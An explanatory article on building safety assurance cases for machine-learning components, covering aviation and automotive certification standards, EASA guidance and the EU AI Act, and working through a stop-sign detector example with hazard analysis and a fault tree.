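# Evidence about an AI component in a system's safety assurance case

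## What is an assurance case, and where does an AI component fit in it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. Developers in nuclear power, rail, defence and aerospace have long written such cases, mostly for systems with hand-written software. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now also contain components that learned their behaviour from data, such as a program that finds road signs in camera images. The maker of such a product still has to argue that the whole product is safe, and part of that argument rests on claims about the learned component.

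Those claims need a kind of evidence that claims about ordinary software do not. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way developers build these components, using sets of representative data in place of a detailed specification. An assessor therefore has no full written description of the right behaviour to check the program against.

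### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The examples in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from a British safety consultancy, range from the safety of a whole system during shutdown to "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a recorded artefact offered to support a claim, such as a test report, an analysis, an audit of a dataset or a record from the field. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is a reason to believe the claim. The international standard for assurance cases, available as BSI's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, also requires explicit assumptions. It sets no requirements on the quality of these parts, so a conforming case can still be a poor argument.

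For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned program that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. A simple conventional monitor watches voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. A case for this design might start from the claim "Charging will not cause thermal runaway". Two narrower claims could support it: the monitor recognises every dangerous state in time, and it then blocks the estimate. Engineers could feed false sensor readings into the system and offer the test report as evidence. The argument would be that the estimator's errors do no harm because the monitor blocks dangerous estimates before they affect charging. One assumption would be that the monitor's own sensors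 work.

Writing the argument out makes its weak point easy to find. Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. If the monitor misses some kind of error, the developer needs another claim, such as that the estimator rarely reports too little charge, and evidence for it. An AI component enters a safety case in this way, as the subject of a claim on which a claim about the larger system depends.

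Engineers often draw their cases as diagrams, commonly in one of two notations. Adelard's Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has a node for each of its three elements, though the argument node is optional where the reasoning is obvious. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) now defines it. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a step of reasoning is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". It also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The choice of notation matters less than the content of the case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, criticised GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also warned that starting a case from the goal "the aircraft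 is acceptably safe" can lead to overconfidence, because its writers then look for support rather than gaps.

### Who requires a case, and what certification is

In certification, an authority or a body it recognises formally accepts that a system meets the applicable rules. The developer makes the case, and the authority or body decides whether to accept the system.

Some certification involves no explicit assurance case. Under prescriptive rules, the applicant shows that it followed a set process, which is expected to produce the necessary evidence. Under other regimes, the regulator judges the argument itself. Paterson and colleagues list nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the fields where standards or regulations require a safety case. NASA's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) also reports recommendations to use assurance cases in aerospace,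 for procurement and mission assurance.

Explicit arguments are particularly useful when nobody yet knows which process is good enough. Paterson and colleagues point out that safety cases were useful in this way when conventional software first spread into safety-related systems. The car industry's specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), rests on similar reasoning. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology moves too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product, so the document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

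### The encompassing system

ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "encompassing system" for the system that contains the AI part and is the source of its safety requirements. In a car, this is the driving function with its sensors, software and brakes. Skoglund and colleagues describe a vehicle-level function that contains an "AI system", which in turn contains one or more "AI components". Each component is either a model or a piece of pre- or post-processing around a model. Many engineers use the term more loosely, for the model and its immediate processing together. This usage is more convenient because the pieces are integrated into the vehicle as a unit.

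What counts as a model also depends on the definition. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) observe in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the European Union's AI Act defines AI so broadly that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could qualify. The definition in ISO/PAS 8800 is narrower and covers constructs that produce inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

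The specification leaves hazard analysis, the search for ways the vehicle could cause harm, to engineers at vehicle level, who pass requirements for the AI component down to its developers. The developers must report back if the component cannot meet a requirement or meets it only for some inputs. The designers of the encompassing system can then restrict the operating conditions, add a different type of sensor or build in redundancy.

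Deriving the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's is a known difficulty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the component. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person takes over on request. Nolte and colleagues likewise find that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between vehicle and component but gives no method for it.

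### A stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, illustrates these terms with an automated car's detection of road signs, especially stop signs. A video camera supplies a stream of images. Pre-processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each image, and it may reject one that is too dark or too noisy. The learned detector then draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, for example as a type of road sign. These results go into an object database together with information from other channels. The database tracks where objects are and where they are heading. A decision component reads the database and controls the brakes, accelerator and steering.

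Hawkins also co-wrote the paper by Paterson and colleagues, which uses the same detector. Both texts are worked examples from one research group, and neither documents a vehicle in service. They exclude broken hardware and ordinary programming faults and focus on functional insufficiencies, which are limits of the model that cause unsafe output even when the hardware works and the code runs as written.

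### Why "this model is safe" is not yet a claim

A supplier cannot show that this detector is safe by looking at the detector alone, because harm comes from what the car does, which also depends on the rest of the chain. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed. But the same sign appears in many successive images, so the decision component has several chances to register it, and a single miss may have no effect. How many misses are tolerable depends on the camera's frame rate, the decision component's logic, and the car's speed and brakes, none of which is a property of the model.

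A detector can also cause danger when its label is correct. Paterson and colleagues imagine a car approaching a motorway exit, where a sign applies only to traffic leaving the road. If the detector identifies the sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway. The detection would still count as correct in an accuracy score based only on labels.

The component's role matters just as much. The battery estimator feeds both the display of remaining range and the functions that prevent overcharging. On the display, an error of a few per cent is a nuisance to the driver. The same error could matter much more if charging stopped based on the estimate alone, though less so if a good monitor checked the estimate first.

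Whether an AI component is acceptable also depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and light. A detector that fails in thick fog may be acceptable only if the car will not drive itself in thick fog. If the manufacturer sells the car in a country with different signs, the old test results may no longer support the claim, even though the model has not changed. For this reason, Hawkins describes the inputs in two ways. One description covers the world the car drives through and follows the structure of ISO 34503, a standard for specifying operational design domains. The other covers the data that reach the model, including image size and resolution. The description of the world is harder to get right, and Paterson and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how to assure that it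 is complete.

A usable claim has to include all of this. Paterson and colleagues' top claim in a component's case is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment, with the system's architecture stated as context. This claim rests on an open assumption that the vehicle's engineers identified the right requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, even flawless evidence about the detector would not reveal it.

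This dependence on context is not specific to AI, since a hand-written sign detector would also need a system, a role and a domain. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of what people call the AI assurance problem is the problem of operating in an open world, where nobody can foresee every situation. For example, it is hard to decide whether a car should obey a stop sign half hidden by a hedge, however engineers build the detector. They regard three narrower problems as specific to AI: nobody can follow how a large model arrives at its output, a slight change in the input can change that output sharply, and engineers have to base part of the safety argument on properties of datasets, such as their labels and their coverage of the possible inputs. Most of the additional evidence about an AI component concerns these three problems.

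### AMLAS

The University of York's method for collecting that evidence is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS, launched in 2022. It runs alongside development in six stages:

1. In scoping, engineers describe the component's function, its system and its environment, and settle which of the system's safety requirements apply to it.
2. In the requirements stage, they restate these as measurable properties of a model and check that the new wording preserves the original intent.
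3. In the data stage, they specify what the data must be like, gather separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and check the sets against the specification.
4. In the learning stage, developers train candidate models, record their choices and reasons, and select one with the help of the internal test data.
5. In verification, assessors test the selected model on data that played no part in its development, and add mathematical proofs where these are feasible.
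6. In deployment, engineers install the model on its real hardware, test it inside the system and plan how to monitor it in use.

Each stage produces records and part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one gives a bad result. Together, the stages result in a safety case for the component, which the developers of the larger system then have to fit into the system's own safety case.

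Teams have tried AMLAS on a system that recommends sepsis treatment, a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system. These trials are good evidence that people can carry out the method, but weaker evidence that it makes products safer, and Paterson and colleagues say that their evaluation is still under way. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for its weak links to the system-level case. The criticism seems partly fair. The deployment stage does include monitoring, but Paterson and colleagues describe their framework for assurance throughout a component's life as unfinished, and they advise combining AMLAS with guidance that covers the wider system.

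They also limit the kind of model. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and does not go on learning in use. According to a footnote, the work is primarily about conventional models, such as image classifiers, and not generative AI, such as large language models. This leaves a gap, because researchers are already studying language models as parts of vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for such a vehicle around the hazard of delayed steering. It finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and in ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a fault, are incomplete for this purpose.

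For conventional models, the records that AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 call for fall into six groups.

| What the evidence is about | What it should help to show | Typical records |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The measurable properties asked of the model capture what the system needs from it | Allocated safety requirements; expert reviews; simulation results |
| Data | The data suit the requirements and the operational design domain | Data specification and its justification; log of how the data were gathered; validation results |
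| Development process | The choices made in training were appropriate | Development log with reasons for the type of model and training method |
| Model behaviour | The finished model meets its requirements on unfamiliar inputs | Internal test results; verification results; proofs |
| Integration | The model still performs on its real hardware and inside the system | Platform validation report; integration tests; system validation report |
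| Operation | The assumptions behind the case continue to hold in use | Log of deployment assumptions; monitoring records; field data |

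## What do certification rules ask of software, and what do they add for a learned model?

Any certified software needs some of the records in these six groups, and the others are new. Civil aviation is a good field for telling them apart because its rules for ordinary software are unusually detailed. The main standard is DO-178C, which an international committee completed in 2011 and Europe publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as the means of showing that airborne software complies with their rules, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

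### What DO-178C requires of ordinary software

DO-178C sets objectives, and the applicant produces records showing that it has met them. The number of objectives that apply depends on how bad the effects of a software failure could be. Engineers judge this in the aircraft's safety assessment and assign the software a level from A to E.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
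|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| Hazardous, such as fatal injury to a few people | B | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | C | 62 | Statements |
| Minor | D | 26 | None |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | None |

For example, a function might warn the pilots when the aircraft strays from its selected altitude. The system's engineers give the software team the requirement that, in flight, the warning shall sound whenever the deviation exceeds 200 feet. The team refines this into requirements detailed enough to program from and writes the code, which includes a decision with two conditions (the deviation is over 200 feet, and the aircraft is airborne). The team also records trace links in both directions, so that an auditor can find the code for a requirement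 or the requirement behind a line of code. Code that traces to no requirement is an audit finding, because it may do something nobody intended.

Reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code against one another. Testers then derive tests from the requirements, each with an expected result, such as silence at 150 feet or a warning at 250. They also test boundary values and abnormal inputs, including a missing altitude reading. They don't need to test every altitude. A test at 250 feet also covers 260, because both values go through the same comparison with the same outcome.

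Structural coverage analysis measures which parts of the code these tests have exercised. At level C, every statement must have run. At level B, every decision must also have come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The altitude warning needs three tests: deviating in flight (warning), on course in flight (silence) and deviating on the ground (silence). A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. If some code remains unexercised, a test or requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

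These records show that the code does what its requirements state. They are weaker evidence that the requirements are right, which is mainly the responsibility of the system's engineers. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, as its designers had specified. DO-178C also has no method for converting a software level, such as "level A", into a probability of error per hour.

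### What each activity loses

Suppose a team tried to approve the stop-sign detector in this way. It could write a high-level requirement, such as "the detector shall find stop signs 50 metres away in daylight", but not the detailed requirements that should come next, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a stop sign looks like. Instead, the developers supply labelled images, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (possibly millions) by which the model multiplies its inputs.

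Bezzecchi and colleagues see only limited scope for direct **traceability** between requirements and a learned model's implementation, because people cannot interpret individual weights. A team can still trace a model to the dataset and training run that produced it, which helps when someone has to investigate an odd result, but this does not show what any given weight is for. DO-178C has a category for data that affect how a program behaves without being part of its code, such as a file of settings for one type of aircraft. An applicant might try to place the weights in this category, but it would then have to show that their values are correct, and no requirement states what the correct value of a weight would be.

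**Reviews** reveal much less about a learned model than about conventional software. A competent reviewer can still check the code in the usual way, both the training scripts and the short program that runs the neural network. But whether the detector recognises a faded sign depends on the weights, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading them.

**Requirements-based tests** still apply to a learned model, but they provide weaker evidence. The label on each image supplies an expected result, so a tester can tell whether the detector passed. But the tester can't assume that one test stands for many, because the detector may classify two photographs of the same sign differently, even if they were taken a second apart and go through the same instructions. The tester has to treat the images as a sample and estimate how often the detector is wrong, and the estimate is reliable only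 to the extent that the sample resembles real driving. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone is insufficient because no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. This is also true of much ordinary software, but the structure of an ordinary program gives testers grounds for dividing the inputs into groups that the program treats alike.

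**Structural coverage** loses nearly all its value. In many networks, each artificial neuron performs the same small calculation:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x* values are the neuron's inputs, the *w* values are its weights and *b* is a constant that training also sets. The code's only decision is whether the sum is negative. For almost any image, the sum is negative for some neurons and positive for others, so one image exercises both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so the same image also satisfies the stricter rule for level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues state that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the detector useless but leave coverage at 100%. Coverage is still informative for the code around the model, such as the code that rejects dark images, because it has ordinary branches.

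**Rigour set by severity** means that at a higher level, the applicant does more of the same activities and has more of them checked independently. This adds little confidence where the activities reveal little about the model. The severity of a failure still determines how much confidence the system needs, but in that case DO-178C provides no way to obtain it. This explains why the new aviation documents exclude the most critical uses.

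### The industry's statement of concerns

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. Its first product was a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021; AIR6988, or ER-022 in Europe). The analysis reviews existing aerospace standards for software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need.

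Besides the loss of traceability, the committee was concerned about gaps in training data, which can lead to unintended behaviour that customary tests are poor at finding. It was also concerned that engineers characterise a model with probabilities, while the aircraft systems around it rely on definite behaviour. Somebody therefore has to account for the model's uncertainty in the safety analysis, monitoring and behaviour logging.

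According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement's conclusion is that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The code that executes the model still has to meet DO-178C, the electronics must meet the corresponding hardware standard, and the system-level safety assessment stays largely the same. An applicant with a learned component therefore does most of the usual work, plus additional work for the model.

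### What EASA adds

EASA calls the additional work "learning assurance". Its concept paper on AI, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024, extends the customary V-shaped plan, in which each design step has a matching verification step, with a second V for data, training and model verification. Engineers call the result a W. Several of its numbered objectives make up for specific things that the model took away:

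- In place of detailed requirements for the code, the applicant writes requirements for the data, covering matters such as completeness and correct labels. It checks the data against them throughout their management (objective DM-07).
- Because tests are now samples, the applicant chooses performance measures and evaluates the model on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05). It also has to give "quantifiable generalization bounds" (LM-04), meaning a justified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on those already seen.
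- In place of coverage of the code, the applicant shows coverage of the operational design domain (DM-08 and LM-16).
- Developers often compress a model to fit it into an aircraft's computer, for example by rounding its weights. The applicant has to document such changes and show that they did not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06).

The largest change is probably the move from covering code to covering conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and checking data density and model stability in each. Dividing ten conditions, such as light, distance and rain, into five ranges each gives 5¹⁰ cells, or almost ten million. Nobody can be sure that a list of the conditions affecting a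 camera image is complete, whereas a programmer can list every branch in a program.

Explainability is also a new formal requirement. Developers and certifiers need enough insight into the model to justify its behaviour, and pilots or controllers need enough to use its output properly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight is impossible.

None of this is yet a general rule. The concept paper is guidance that EASA applies to individual projects through special conditions. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for what it calls AI trustworthiness. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It covers data-driven AI that assists people or works with them, and it addresses human factors and ethics as well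 as AI assurance. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. According to the terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the regulations due for amendment range from airworthiness and drones to air-traffic control and aerodromes.

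EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules; and "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be remote or absent. It also changes some labels. For instance, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) lists DM-07 as SU-DM-06 in the new issue.

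EASA also sorts AI applications into levels 0 to 3 by how much the system does without a person. These are separate from DO-178C's levels, which run from A (highest) to E and describe how much harm a failure could cause. A system that only advises a pilot could still have a high DO-178C level if the pilot has no time to check the advice. Under the Issue 02 guidance, EASA initially accepts only components without level A or B items, and only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. An applicant can't claim a lower DO-178C level merely because the model is a small part of a larger system.

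### ED-324 and its timetable

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the standard that its statement of concerns called for, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It shares much with EASA's guidance, including the W-shaped process and the idea of learning assurance. The unit of assurance is the "machine learning constituent", defined as one or more models with the data processing needed to run them. Car engineers usually call this a "component", though they use the term more loosely.

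SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting that August, limits the standard's forthcoming first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and to level C at most. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Britain's military aviation regulator, MAA (2025), similarly recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed once trained, within a defined operational design domain.

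The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In ordinary certified software, a wrong output is a defect, and the developer either corrects it or justifies leaving it. But a model with an accepted error rate of 1% can be wrong once in a hundred cases and still meet its requirements. This is workable only if someone has shown that the larger system tolerates both the rate of errors and the way they cluster. Clustering matters because a detector that misses every image of a particular sign is far more dangerous than one that misses one image in a hundred at random.

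ED-324 has taken longer than the committee planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The August presentation announced a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still in draft on 2 October. In December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page gives June 2027 for the supporting information and the use cases, which are likely to matter to applicants because they will show how to apply the objectives. Until the standard is published, each applicant has to agree with the authority on its own means of compliance, which adds to the cost.

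### The FAA's approach

The FAA has begun with individual applications and intends to generalise later. Its best-documented case is a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computation. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, the data and the training. The FAA then approved a document that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules.

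Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if applicants supply robust data and analyses. One of the three, Cofer, works for Collins. The case supports their conclusion, but it is an easy one. The network replaces an existing algorithm, so developers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. The makers of a stop-sign detector have no such algorithm for street photographs, so they depend on human labels. The pilot can also ignore a poor altitude recommendation, whereas an automated car acts on its detector's output.

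The FAA also objects, more basically, that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has described properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. These include expected error on new inputs, statistical confidence in the output, sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs. The FAA also distinguishes the model's behaviour inside its operational design domain from its behaviour outside it.

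### How the road standards divide the work

Car makers have no single counterpart to DO-178C and use several standards that cover different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which hardware breaks or software departs from its specification, such as a memory fault that corrupts a weight in the stop-sign detector. Like DO-178C, it requires more effort where the risk is higher, with levels that depend on the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can control it. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as an intact model failing to recognise a stop sign half covered by snow.

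ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. According to ISO, it tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system, builds on ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and adds a model of how the insufficiencies arise, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It has clauses on datasets, testing, confidence in the software tools used for training, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument while the cars are in use. It also covers AI functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, which is limited to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

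The stop-sign detector clearly needs the additional evidence, but not every AI component does. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology, which might include a small decision tree that an engineer can read from top to bottom.

Three further sets of rules concern the automated vehicle as a whole:

- UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, first appeared in April 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case for the autonomous product and lists a long series of topics that the case has to address, including training data and machine learning. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. It does require independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal a false claim in the case.
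- ISO/TS 5083, which ISO published in 2025, gives guidance on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. The results serve as evidence in the vehicle's safety case. One of its annexes applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.
- UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without supervision on motorway-type roads. The manufacturer has to give the approval authority documents that show how it made the system safe, and the authority audits them and has the car tested. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general, built around a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use. Its parent body planned to vote on the draft in June.

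The ISO and UL documents are voluntary, although a car maker may require them in its contracts with suppliers. The UN regulations bind manufacturers that seek approval in countries that apply them. No UN requirement limits how many stop signs a detector may miss.

### When the EU AI Act applies to products

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk, govern their data, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not require an assurance case, although much of the evidence used to show compliance would also serve in one. Its duties apply to products by two routes, and the difference matters a good deal for a component in a car.

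Medical devices are covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I, the first list of product laws. An AI system on this route is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, or is itself such a product. The Act's duties then apply directly. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk systems outside products, such as those for recruitment, the date is 2 December 2027. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without new duties until it significantly changes the design. The US medical regulator, by contrast, can approve a plan for changes in advance.

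Aircraft and road vehicles are on the second list, Section B, and the amendment moved machinery there too. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to these products. They are to be introduced through each sector's laws, as NPA 2025-07 begins to do for aviation. The AI Act therefore sets no August 2028 deadline for the stop-sign detector, and its maker has to monitor the rules for vehicle approval instead.

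The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that functions meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not count as safety functions. However, a convenience function whose failure would endanger someone still seems to meet the second part of the definition.

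### The regimes compared

| Regime | Evidence required | Who checks it | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Traced requirements, reviews, tests, structural coverage | Aviation authority or its delegates | Voluntary in form, but the accepted means of compliance | In use |
| EASA concept paper | Data checks, generalisation bounds, coverage of the domain, explainability | EASA, project by project | Guidance; special conditions can make parts binding | Issue 02 published; Issue 03 proposed |
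| NPA 2025-07 | AI assurance, human factors, ethics | EASA and national authorities | None until adoption | Draft; responses to comments pending in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Objectives for data, training, model verification and integration | Aviation authority, if it recognises the standard | Voluntary | Draft |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Analyses and tests for malfunctions and for insufficiencies | The manufacturer; independent assessors for higher risks under ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Published |
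| ISO/PAS 8800 | Project-specific assurance argument for the AI system | The manufacturer and its assessors | Voluntary | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety case on listed topics; measurements in service | Independent assessor | Voluntary | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Results of design, verification and validation | The manufacturer and its assessors | Voluntary | Published 2025 |
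| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety documents, audit, vehicle tests | Approval authority | Binding where countries apply it | In force |
| UN draft on automated driving | Safety case, management audit, tests, reports from use | Approval authority | Binding, once in force, where countries apply it | Draft approved in January; vote planned for June |
| EU AI Act, Section A products | Risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy, robustness | Third-party body, or the manufacturer where product law allows | Binding | Product duties apply from 2 August 2028 |

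### Prescribed activities or argued goals

DO-178C is near the prescriptive end of the range of certification regimes, and UL 4600 is near the other end, where an assessor judges an argument. The advantages of prescription are mainly practical. A company can plan the work and tell when it is finished, and an auditor can compare projects without being an expert in every design. A large committee decides what evidence is sufficient, rather than a team with a commercial interest in releasing the product. For conventional software, decades of service experience also support the committee's judgement.

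There is no comparable experience with learned models, and the lack of agreement on levels A and B suggests that a committee cannot simply make up for it. A prescribed list could also do harm, because a team could reach full structural coverage of a neural network in an afternoon and present that as meaningful evidence. An argued case would at least require the team to explain why coverage of the code supports a claim about missed stop signs, which the team could not do. An argued case also lets the applicant adopt a better test method as soon as it exists, without waiting for a new edition of a standard.

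This puts a heavier burden on the assessor, who has to judge the reasoning as well as the records. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that an authority should ask what expertise, documents and access to test evidence it needs to do this. Many authorities may not have these. UL 4600 reduces the problem by listing the topics that a case must cover, which makes omissions easier to spot, but a case can still address a required topic poorly.

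The FAA's complaint about ED-324 raises the separate question of whether the evidence should be about the process or the product. The FAA is right to want measurements of the model itself, because a careful process can yield a poor model. But those measurements can't replace evidence about the process. An error rate of 0.1% means little if the developers had already tuned the detector on the test images or collected every image in one sunny city, and only records of how the team worked can rule out either problem.

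EASA's objectives fall between the two ends of the range. LM-04 requires the applicant to give a bound on generalisation but does not prescribe a method, and EASA has had to sponsor research into practical ones. The applicant has to choose a method and persuade the authority that the result is good enough. This is in effect part of an assurance argument, even if the applicant calls it something else. The agreement between Collins and the FAA came about in much the same way. It now covers several categories of equipment approval, so part of what began as one company's argument may become a routine for later applicants.

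## How is a safety goal for the whole system turned into requirements for the model?

Safety goals for a car concern harm to people, such as injuries in collisions at junctions, while the developers of a stop-sign detector need a target they can measure on images. Engineers usually turn the goal into such a target in five steps. They identify hazards, set an acceptable rate for each, divide that rate among the parts of the system, write safety requirements for the component, and restate these as ML safety requirements, which are measurable properties of the model. The last two steps are weak in the published stop-sign example, because a detector could meet its requirements and still miss far more signs than a sensible goal for the car would allow.

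### Finding hazards and setting a tolerable rate

One common way to look for hazards is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Experts from several disciplines go through the flows of material or data in a system and apply guide words such as "no", "wrong" and "too late" to each. For every possible deviation, they record causes, consequences and remedies. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. When they applied "wrong value" to the data passing from the object detector to the path planner, they identified misclassification as a cause and collision as a possible consequence. One of their remedies was a minimum reliability for the classifier.

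A similar study of the stop-sign detector's output might begin like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | The detector misses a stop sign | The car enters a junction at speed |
| Extra | It reports a stop sign where there is none | The car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it |
| Wrong value | It puts a real sign in the wrong place | The car stops for a sign meant for another road |
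| Too late | Its result arrives after braking should have begun | The car brakes hard or overruns the line |
| Too many | It fills the object database with false objects | The database discards a real one |

The engineers then decide how often each effect may occur, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. Dong and colleagues list several principles for making it. British practice is to reduce a risk until further reduction would take unreasonable effort. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many systems with learned components, Dong and colleagues expect human performance to be the most promising benchmark. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the car with a careful and competent driver, which would give a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Such a benchmark requires data on human performance, which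 Dong and colleagues warn may be lacking for divers and remote operators.

### Dividing the rate with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes, which it joins with logic gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

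Suppose the car may fail to stop at no more than 1 stop sign in 10,000. It fails to stop if the brakes do not respond (1 in 100,000) OR if it has no information about the sign. It has no information about the sign if the detector loses it AND the car's map lacks it (1 in 100). If the detector loses 1 sign in 200, the AND gate gives 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. The OR gate adds 0.00001 for the brakes, and the total of 0.00006 is within the limit of 0.0001.

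Engineers can also work backwards to find how good the detector has to be. Subtracting the brakes' share leaves 0.00009, and dividing this by 0.01 shows that the detector may lose 0.9% of signs, or about 1 in 110. Without the map, it could lose only about 1 in 11,000. The division is valid only if the two causes are independent, which is doubtful for a temporary sign at roadworks because it may well be both dirty and missing from the map.

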